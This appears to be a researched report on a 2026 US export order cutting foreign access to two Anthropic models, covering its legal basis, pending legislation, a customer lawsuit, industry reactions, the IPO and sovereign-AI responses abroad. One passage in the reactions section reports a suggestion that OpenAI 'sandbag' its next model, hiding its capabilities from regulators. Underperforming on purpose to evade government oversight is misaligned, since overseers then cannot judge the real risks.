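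Sanctions can cover services more easily than export controls can. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most US sanctions, already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia, and IEEPA covers transactions as well as exports. Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers this route an even weaker legal basis than the EAR. The Berman Amendment would apply directly, and OFAC has nothing like an is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology addresses risks from foreign adversaries and was designed for imports. Using it to stop a Canadian from buying an American service would mean applying it to exports, and to a country that is not an adversary.

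The law also provides a way to act against foreign spies without treating a prompt as an export. ECRA directs the president to control certain activities of Americans that involve foreign military intelligence services, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a January 2021 rule. Part 734 lists these activities separately from exports of items. Commerce might therefore have been able to prohibit Anthropic from knowingly serving the GRU, wherever its officers were, but it could not have used that power to cut off everyone else.

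### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would settle much of the argument. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins wrote after the vote that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it, so it was not law when Lutnick sent the letter or when he withdrew it.

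The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill, would add "remote access" to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers and let the Bureau of Industry and Security require licenses for it. Remote access means that a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they could not legally import, but its wording is not limited to chips.

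Both Canadian engineers would fall within that definition, because each is a foreign person who uses a network to reach a server somewhere else. It would no longer matter whether the prompt crossed a border or revealed any source code. The definition would not cover an American using Fable 5 in Paris, because she is not a foreign person, although Lutnick's letter required a license for her too. The government would still have to show that the model is an item under ECRA.

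The bill also covers negligent access, but it does not lower the level of intent that prosecutors must prove in criminal cases. The department would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned rules, including the security risk and the economic effects, but would not need their approval.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power in June. After the House vote, its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said that under the current rules "physical export controls do not apply to remote access" (Office of Rep. Michael Lawler, *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The bill and his statement are useful evidence but not decisive. Lawler was talking about physical items such as chips, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant in 2018. Lawmakers sometimes write down a power that an agency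 may already have, to remove doubt. The long run of BIS opinions is stronger evidence, because it shows how the agency understood the law.

### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS acted on remote access to chips before the end of the year. In an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, it began requiring licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies with a parent in one of those places also count, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence"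 is the administration's term for AI.)

This rule had a similar aim, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed a different power in it. BIS attached the license requirement to the chips and to what a data center does with them. When a company sends chips to a data center in Malaysia, for example, the shipment is the export, and BIS can restrict it because of who will use the chips. BIS does not need to argue that a Chinese company receives an export each time it runs a program there. BIS had taken a similar approach in a January 2026 chip rule, which required license applicants to list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries, and required the final recipient of the chips to screen out unauthorized users.

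BIS could do the same with a model if Anthropic wanted to put its weights on a server abroad, by making the license depend on who would use that server. When Fable 5 runs in the United States, there is no shipment for BIS to put conditions on, so the November rule does not fill the gap in the June order. BIS also tied the new control to chips, which avoided the question of whether remote use is itself an export.

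China made a similar distinction in draft export controls published on 16 October 2026, which cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft would restrict the deployment of controlled models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese developer might therefore need permission to install a controlled model in Toronto, but not to answer a prompt from there. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, much as the EAR exempt published software. The draft shows that a government can control models without treating every foreign user as the recipient of an export, though it is not evidence of what American law means.

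### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

One customer, Legion LegalTech, raised these questions in a lawsuit filed on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Their prompts raised the same issue as the prompt from Toronto. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

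Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a temporary block. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could never regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Legion said in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that access to a model in the cloud is not a release, and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

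The government could have questioned how much of the harm came from the order. Lutnick's letter did not prohibit Legion's American staff from using Fable 5. They lost access because Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. That argument would have been much weaker for the developers in Canada, whom the letter covered.

The judge never had to decide this, because Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week after Legion sued and the company dropped the case once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, told Law360 that the case "was never just about Legion" but about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. Her firm, Spencer Fane, reposted the remarks on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on the issue she raised, or on whether answering a prompt is an export.

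## How did US AI companies, investors and policy experts react?

Most public comment on the order was hostile, even from people with little sympathy for Anthropic. Many critics accepted that the government might need to restrict a dangerous model, but objected that it had done so overnight, for nearly all foreigners, through an unpublished letter to one company. Investors were calmer, and five months later Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing on record.

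### Companies and trade associations

The big AI companies seem to have said little about the order as policy. Most industry comments came from employees on social media. Yo Shavit of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, wrote in a post quoted by the newsletter thezvi that unless the policy changed, OpenAI researchers on visas would probably lose access to internal models within a couple of months and be unable to do their jobs. Ryan Brewer, an OpenAI engineer, predicted that the best AI would eventually be available only "in a small set of buildings in the Bay Area" if the government continued this way, according to *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026), a collection of social media posts.

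Trade associations had been more outspoken about the Pentagon dispute. In March, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and three other groups told the White House that labeling any American company a supply-chain risk would "inevitably lead to unintended consequences", as CCIA (2026) reported. Trade groups do not appear to have sent a similar joint letter about the June order, possibly because it lasted only 18 days and they did not have time to agree on a text.

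*An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which Alex Stamos organized, came closest to a joint industry position. It disputed the seriousness of the flaw and asked Lutnick and Cairncross to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks in future. UNB reported that the signers included representatives of Adobe and Nvidia, though an employee's signature does not amount to a company position.

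### Fear that any model could be next

On the night of the order, Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers, as quoted by Martin (2026) in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. The company reasoned that no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks.

Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. That made an industry-wide halt unlikely, but it strengthened the complaint that officials were treating Anthropic differently.

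Developers could change their behavior to avoid a similar order. The cloud analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" on research and said OpenAI might think twice before releasing its next model, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggested that OpenAI should "sandbag" its next release, meaning hold back or play down what the model can do, so that the government would leave it alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, could not tell whether Patel was joking but thought the incentive to sandbag was real. If developers did hide their models' abilities, officials would know less about the risks they were trying to control.

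Peter Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He wrote that if reports of Amazon's role were true, the country might be stumbling into a system in which AI companies test each other's models before the government allows their release. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells rival models, and Linthicum told Roytburg that Amazon would "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". This rivalry is a reason to be cautious about relying on competitors as testers, but it does not show that Amazon acted to hurt Anthropic.

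### Complaints about unequal and inconsistent treatment

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who favor export controls. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called targeted controls on access to models "prudent". But he said it was "highly questionable" to control a single model for every country without warning, and "just absurd" to extend the restriction to foreigners inside the United States. He also criticized the Commerce Department for allowing powerful AI chips to go to China while preventing American companies from releasing their own models.

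Dean Ball made the same comparison, calling it "baffling" that an administration in favor of selling advanced chips to China would cut off Britain from the best American models. The order treated Britain and China alike, which the administration could not explain just by arguing that a chip sale and access to a model with unusual hacking abilities carry different risks.

Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of AI regulation, called the decision "truly outrageous". He expected many people to say that Anthropic had brought it on itself by inviting government control, and he urged them to judge the decision on its merits. He saw it as a step toward political control of the industry, along with the executive order of 2 June, which gave the NSA a larger role, and talk of the government taking stakes in AI companies.

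Others blamed Anthropic's warnings about its own products. Peter Girnus, a researcher at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws, wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". But he doubted that the controls would last, citing the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and activists got around the rules by printing the source code of one program, PGP, as a book. Ball rejected the idea that Anthropic could not complain because it had asked for regulation. He replied that there are many ways to regulate AI and that the administration had picked a very bad one.

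### Support for government power with a public process

Many critics wanted Congress to set the rules. Rozenshtein argued that if Washington wanted to switch frontier models on and off as national security assets, Congress had to provide meaningful standards and a defined process. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, expected the federal government to regulate AI developers aggressively in any case, but saw it as an open question whether Congress and the public would have a say or the country would get "just opaque executive action".

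AI Village, a community of security and AI specialists that helped draft the open letter, accepted that countries have a right to regulate their companies. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* asked for a "more grounded and transparent process". Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem.

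*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in AI educator Andrew Ng's newsletter, was more skeptical of any government role in model releases. It warned of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving a few established companies and only a few models are released. If the government did intervene, the article called for a predictable process with standards that companies know in advance. The newsletter disclosed that Ng sits on Amazon's board.

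### Who supported the order?

The administration gave the clearest defense of the order, with a senior official telling FOX Business that Anthropic's response to the jailbreak was to blame. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

Unqualified support was less common outside government. Ball criticized the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for apparently calling the controls "based", internet slang for admirable. Ball said Andreessen had earlier treated a much milder Biden-era rule, which required developers to tell the government about their safety practices, as an existential threat to American AI.

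Some people who want to stop superintelligence development welcomed the precedent more than the order itself. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that the government had shown it could act suddenly against AI, and that a ban on superintelligence could come just as suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, was unsure whether the order would turn out well. He disliked that it was selective and thought officials would probably reverse it, but he hoped it would make investors more hesitant to fund ever-larger models. Neither defended the government's finding about the Amazon jailbreak.

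### Amodei's proposal, two days before the order

On 10 June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States should regulate powerful AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough, and his main example was the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview.

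Amodei proposed mandatory tests for models above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. A government agency could run them, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could then block the release of a dangerous model or withdraw one already on sale.

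Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a more detailed legislative proposal aimed mainly at the federal government, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its lead or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

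The order is consistent with the power Amodei wanted the government to have, but not with how he wanted it to use that power.

| | Amodei's proposal | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Cybersecurity and three other areas | Foreign military intelligence in the letter, a cyber jailbreak in officials' accounts |
| Models | All above a threshold of computing power | Two from one company |
| Evidence | Assessment by a qualified third party | Amazon's report, which the NSA reportedly verified |
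| Legal basis | A new law | Existing export control law |
| Limits on officials | Protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" | No published standard and no interagency review |

The evidence row is the least clear-cut. Amodei was willing to let a government agency assess models, so the NSA's reported check partly fits his plan. Amazon does not fit it, because the government had not authorized or inspected the company as an evaluator. The NSA also published no standard for what Anthropic's model had to withstand.

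The government could reasonably reply that Congress had not passed the law Amodei wanted, so officials who believed the danger was urgent had to use the powers they already had. Amodei also did not explain in the essay what should happen to a model already on sale while testers examine a new problem. Any such law would probably need an emergency power, and limits on favoritism and arbitrary decisions would be hardest to enforce when officials are in a hurry. Even so, the government could have named a standard and given Anthropic its evidence in writing without waiting for Congress.

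### The share listing

The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which on 1 June had confidentially filed draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO). It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). The day after the order, Fortune warned that investors might doubt that Anthropic could stay at the cutting edge if the government kept restricting its models.

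The first market signal came from a contract on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid that let traders bet on Anthropic's future share price. It fell by about 4%, then more than recovered within days, according to Oninvest. Traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*, so the contract's price is weak evidence of what large investors thought.

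FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared the forecaster's predictions from before the order with those of 18 June and found that the order made bad outcomes more likely but hardly changed the central forecast.

| FutureSearch's forecast | Before the order | 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Median IPO date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
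| Chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |
| Median market value 90 days after the IPO | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Low end of the range for that value | $750 billion | $627 billion |

FutureSearch attributed the higher median value to SpaceX's successful IPO, and the lower worst case to the order. It expected the listing to be delayed, mainly because Anthropic would have to disclose the order to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose questions could push the listing into 2027. After the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised the worst case to about $720 billion, still below its original figure because investors now knew that the government could shut down Anthropic's best model.

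Anthropic described the June restrictions in its prospectus, the document a company gives potential investors, and warned that similar government actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company said such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome. It also warned that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Companies list many possible dangers in a prospectus, so these warnings are not evidence that Anthropic had already lost customers because of the order.

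Despite the risk, Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock* (Ortutay, 2026). The initial $81 billion offering beat SpaceX's record of about $75 billion. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks managing the sale had bought all the extra shares available to them. That brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at $83 each.

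Ortutay listed market volatility, a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress and growing public hostility to AI among investors' worries that week, but not the June order. Anthropic might have sold its shares for more without the order, but the sale still beat expectations.

### Standing with US customers

No published figure isolates the revenue Anthropic lost to the shutdown. FutureSearch expected little damage because Anthropic's fastest-growing product, the programming tool Claude Code, ran mostly on models the order did not affect. FutureSearch kept its forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion.

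Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months. He considered this growth slow by the company's standards. His explanations included customers' dislike of Fable 5's data retention rules and of several Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI, and a possible seasonal dip, but not the June shutdown.

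The order may have won Anthropic some goodwill. Many users had complained about Fable 5's strict safeguards during launch week, and Ball joked that the administration had restored the popularity Anthropic had just thrown away. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI software and media company Every, predicted that the ban would end within days and increase demand for Fable 5, but also distract Anthropic's staff.

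On 15 June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Roytburg reported. It had begun moving them after the dispute over military use earlier in the year, so the June order did not cause the move.

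## Did customers and governments abroad turn to other suppliers?

Suppliers outside the United States reported a rush of interest after the order, but there is little public evidence that customers moved much work to them. Cohere of Toronto and Mistral of Paris, two of the main alternatives, both raised record sums in the following months, though both had been growing quickly before June. Governments reacted more visibly than companies, and Canada went furthest by agreeing in October to buy a stake in Cohere.

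### Cohere's enquiries

Cohere, a Toronto company, builds language models for businesses and governments. On 15 June, three days after the order, its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Bloomberg's technology program that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds", meaning unsolicited enquiries. According to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, she said some came from businesses that wanted more than one supplier, and others from governments outside the United States and China that worried about losing access. Investors also wanted advice. Augure, another Toronto AI company, reported a large increase in emails and requests.

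Pineau gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt a similar account, saying the phone had been "ringing constantly" and Cohere's sales pipeline was full. She also hoped investors would spread their money more widely, which would let Cohere train larger models, according to osna.fm's *Anthropic US Restrictions Propel Global Demand for Non-American AI Competitors*. She therefore had a reason to stress the demand, and she gave no figures in these remarks. Companies can also enquire without intending to switch.

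Cohere's founders had been warning about a cutoff for some time. In a podcast recorded before the order, Nick Frosst said that if a single country supplies all your technology and sometimes shuts off access, "that's not a foundation you can build on" (BetaKit, *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*). Aidan Gomez, the chief executive, made the argument more forcefully after the order. Interviewed for *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026), he compared dependence on one AI provider to a computer system with a single point of failure.

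The argument serves Cohere's commercial interests, but the order confirmed its main prediction. A foreign government made a supplier withdraw a model that paying customers were using, and those customers could do nothing about it. Whether Cohere offers better protection depends on how a customer runs Cohere's models.

### How running a model in-house protects a customer

A provider can cut off a customer who uses a model through an API just by refusing the customer's requests. Cohere can instead give a customer the model and the software needed to run it, which the customer installs in its own data center, if necessary on machines with no internet connection. Gomez told Nolan that Cohere then has no remote access and cannot revoke the service.

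Imagine a hospital in Munich that uses AI to summarize patient records. The table compares what a foreign government could do under four arrangements.

| How the hospital gets its model | Effect of an order to the supplier to stop service | What the hospital still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| API to servers in the United States | The service can stop immediately | The whole service |
| The same American service, hosted in Germany | The service can still stop, because the supplier controls it | The whole service |
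| A licensed model on the hospital's own servers, with no remote access | The installed version keeps running | Updates, technical support and new chips |
| An open-weight model on the hospital's own servers | The installed version keeps running | New chips, and either outside help or its own experts |

Hosting the service in Germany may help with data protection rules, but it does little to prevent a cutoff. On 12 June, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access in every region. The French AI and Digital Council's note on the order's consequences for Europe, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), warned that keeping data and computing in France would not stop someone from switching off American services there.

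Gomez (2026) proposed three tests of real independence in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, an article published during the G7 summit: whether the customer controls how the model behaves and when it changes, whether outsiders can reach the customer's data or systems, and whether everything would keep running if an outside service shut down. The Munich hospital would fail the third test if its in-house model had to contact Cohere every morning to confirm its license.

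The protection is strongest for the version the customer already has. A supplier can still withhold the next one, and an old model loses value quickly when competitors keep improving. That might not matter for a year or more to a customer summarizing patient records, but it would matter much sooner to a security team facing attackers who use newer models.

Chips are another weak point for sovereign AI, meaning attempts by countries or organizations to run AI under their own control. Asplund writes in *$100B sovereign AI boom* that almost every such project relies on processors from the American company Nvidia. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries. Gomez acknowledged that most countries cannot own every part of the system, and told Nolan that democracies should share capacity and back a few "champions", a group Cohere would hope to join.

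### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, France's best-known AI company, publishes the weights of its models and also sells computing capacity and business software. Its growth began long before the order. Chief executive Arthur Mensch said in February 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. Asplund, writing before the order, linked some of the demand to European distrust of the Trump administration, and noted that Mistral had reported that its business tripled in Trump's first 100 days back in office.

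On 8 September, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion ($24 billion). Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that South Korea's Samsung and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund had invested in Mistral for the first time. A year earlier, investors had valued the company at €11.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. The new valuation includes the €3 billion raised, so investors valued the existing business at roughly €18 billion, about 50% more than the year before. That increase was smaller than the revenue growth Mensch had reported by February.

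In its funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral attributed rising demand to customers' worries about long-term dependence, data rules and control over where their AI runs. The order may have strengthened those worries, but the announcement did not mention it and so is not direct evidence that it did.

In *US ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 triggers rapid adoption*, the technology writer Janakiram MSV reported that new open-weight coding models from Cohere and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu gave businesses outside the United States several fallbacks within a week of the order. He compared the situation to hardware purchasing, where a company keeps a list of approved substitutes in case a supplier disappears. He said two of the releases were already on the way when the order arrived. The order could have made companies more interested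 in those two models, but it did not cause the developers to build them.

Open weights are useful to a worried buyer because the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. They also let the buyer run a model outside the country it came from. The French telecommunications company Orange compared using a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. Orange told Reuters that the model sends no data abroad when it runs on the company's own servers, Marchandon reports in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*.

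The comparison covers data and access but not model quality. A downloaded model can still contain biases or security weaknesses from its training. In his G7 article, Gomez warned that models developed with state influence could spread that influence abroad, and he wanted customers to be able to adapt a model to their own laws and languages. His warning also helps Cohere compete with free Chinese models.

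The lack of strong European open-weight models made Chinese ones more attractive. Octave Klaba, chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters that European open models were "not impressive" and that the leading American developers had moved to closed ones. US restrictions on closed models could therefore push some European customers toward Chinese technology, although one of the US government's stated worries was that China might benefit from Anthropic's models.

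### What European companies were already doing

Reuters asked several large European companies about the order at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris the following week. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models.

Siemens used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alongside Nvidia's Nemotron and other American and European models. Renault worked with Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and others, but said it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way. ChapsVision, which has won French and German government contracts to replace the American data company Palantir, used Anthropic and OpenAI models as well as Mistral and Qwen.

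Marchandon concluded that the order was pushing such companies to diversify faster. That is plausible, but the executives were mostly describing a policy they already had. ChapsVision defined sovereignty as having a credible alternative ready if an important service disappears. A company can do that and still send most of its work to an American model.

Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' industrial software and automation business, said independence did not require self-sufficiency: "autarky is absolutely not the way to do it". Orange put more weight on control, saying the restrictions had shown why Europe needs an AI service "that will never be switched off on a whim". But its own solution was to be able to run any open model, including Chinese ones.

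Cost was another reason to diversify. AI providers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text, and automated agents can use huge numbers of them. Orange expected its executives to be "obsessed with cost per token" by the end of the year, and Renault said rising token costs were forcing it to adapt. If either company moved routine work to an open-weight model in the autumn, it might have done so to save money. Anthropic's rule that it would keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days also gave companies with sensitive data a reason to look elsewhere.

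European executives also differed on how much should change because of the order. Arno Schäfer, chief executive of the Finnish cloud provider UpCloud, told Fortune that customers now saw digital sovereignty as a matter of business continuity. UpCloud would benefit if they left American providers. Marc Warner, who leads the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cutoff seriously before. But he advised companies to reduce their most important dependencies gradually, because they had no ready replacement (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*).

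Birchall cites a survey by the cloud platform CUDO Compute that shows why many companies hesitated. In Britain, 46% of organizations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they decided where to run AI. Warner said most executives he spoke to still made the same calculation after the order.

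American suppliers could also change their products to keep these customers. Capgemini, a French technology consultancy, told Reuters that most AI providers were developing alternatives to remote access because Europe was too large a market to lose. Amazon had opened a European Sovereign Cloud in January, and Microsoft was selling systems that governments could run without an internet connection, according to Asplund. If Anthropic or OpenAI offered their best models in that form, European buyers could get much of the protection they wanted without changing supplier. But the model weights would then have to leave the United States, and the US government has a much stronger legal claim to control weights than to control the answers a model produces.

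### How foreign governments responded

Within a day of the order, European politicians called for more investment in homegrown technology, Euronews (2026) reported. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said, "A country dependent on others for technology can be disconnected overnight." He wanted France to build on companies such as Mistral and OVHcloud, according to *Between outrage and political pressure*.

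The European Commission was more restrained, saying it was assessing the practical effects. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He also said the shutdown further illustrated why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty, The Decoder reported. In early June, before the order, the Commission had announced a package to strengthen Europe's semiconductor and cloud industries.

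The French AI and Digital Council thought that package addressed supply but not demand. It wanted governments to create demand too, mainly by favoring European suppliers in public purchasing, and to make it easier for customers to switch between services. It also advised every organization to keep an up-to-date assessment of its dependence on foreign providers. Such measures could matter more than another research grant, because Mistral needs customers who will pay for its models even when an American one is slightly better.

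In its note, the council described the order as the arrival of the "kill switch", a remote cutoff that Europeans had long discussed as a threat. It gave two earlier examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order by Trump, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Both cases involved sanctions on a particular country or person, whereas the order of 12 June also affected allies whom Washington had not accused of anything. The council still thought it unlikely that ordinary services such as office software would be cut off on a large scale or for long.

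The council also saw an opportunity to recruit foreign developers from American AI companies, because the order had threatened those developers' access to models at work. It admitted that France was poorly placed to benefit, because the country had hardly any employers working on the most advanced AI apart from Mistral and a few others.

The shutdown coincided with a summit of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, in Évian, France. *Europe's AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* (Jungco, 2026) reports that officials and executives used the summit and VivaTech to debate how far Europe should depend on American AI companies. Amodei attended a working lunch on AI with the leaders on 17 June. Gomez, who also took part in the discussions, told Nolan that leaders and AI executives had largely agreed that democracies should coordinate standards and regulation.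 He also wanted them to invest in shared computing capacity. That would be harder than coordination because governments would have to agree on who pays and whose companies benefit.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used the order to argue for more suppliers. According to Techstrong.it, he said that "nobody has done anything wrong", but that countries would be doing something wrong if they accepted the situation and did not diversify.

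### Canada's stake in Cohere

On 29 October Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) in Cohere. In return, Cohere must remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada. By 2030 it must also create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there. The government will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

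Canada's investment in Cohere is the firmest financial commitment a foreign government has made to an alternative supplier since the order. Carney's reasons for it resemble his warning in June. He called it an investment in "choice, in security" and said sovereignty depended on being able to build and govern AI. But he did not mention the order in that statement, and Canada had other motives. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, described such stakes as part of a strategy to keep leading AI companies from moving abroad.

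Canada was also trying to depend less on the United States. Rieger (2026) reported in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* that Carney announced the investment on the first day of a summit with the European Union, as part of an effort to build an alliance of "middle powers". In February, four months before the order, Canada and Germany had signed a declaration on AI and launched a joint technology alliance. The order probably made the investment easier to defend, but Canada was already seeking partners other than the United States.

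European and Canadian ideas of sovereignty may also conflict. Europe's cloud act defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, but nobody has tested that definition yet, according to Stan (2026) in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*. Cohere has promised Canada that it will stay Canadian. If European officials apply the definition strictly, a German ministry might have trouble treating Cohere as a sovereign supplier, even when the model runs entirely on the ministry's own machines.

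### Contracts and revenue after June

The table lists the main deals involving Cohere and Mistral from September onward, with what is known about their origins.

| Date in 2026 | Deal | Link to events before the order |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Mistral raises €3 billion | Revenue had already grown 20-fold in the year to February |
| 16 September | Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha sign a merger agreement | They had announced the merger in April |
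| 5 October | Cohere and the consultancy PwC form a business alliance, starting in Canada | None reported |
| October | Cohere buys Aisle, a Czech AI cybersecurity startup | None reported |
| 29 October | Cohere completes the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion | The lead investor had committed its money in April |

The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). The merger also shows how hard it is for a company to survive on demand for sovereignty alone. Asplund wrote that Aleph Alpha once built its own large models but failed to keep up and moved into consulting.

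Estimates of Cohere's value from before and after the order could have affected investors are nearly the same, so investors do not seem to have added much for months of extra demand. By 23 June, as Nolan noted, the Financial Times had valued the combined Cohere and Aleph Alpha at around $20 billion. In October, Bloomberg put Cohere's valuation at $20.5 billion before the new investment. Cohere's own, larger figure of C$35.7 billion appears to include the full C$7 billion it hoped to raise. However, investors may have fixed part of the price in April, when Schwarz Group, a German retailer, committed about $600 million.

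Cohere's sales figures seem to support the claim of a shift better, but they show no obvious jump. By the end of September, its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its continuing contracts) was more than 165% higher than twelve months earlier, and it had 300 customers, 20 times as many as before, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*. But more than eight of those twelve months came before the order. Recurring revenue had grown even faster in 2025, by an estimated 287%, according to *Cohere*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, so the slowdown does not show that the order had no effect.

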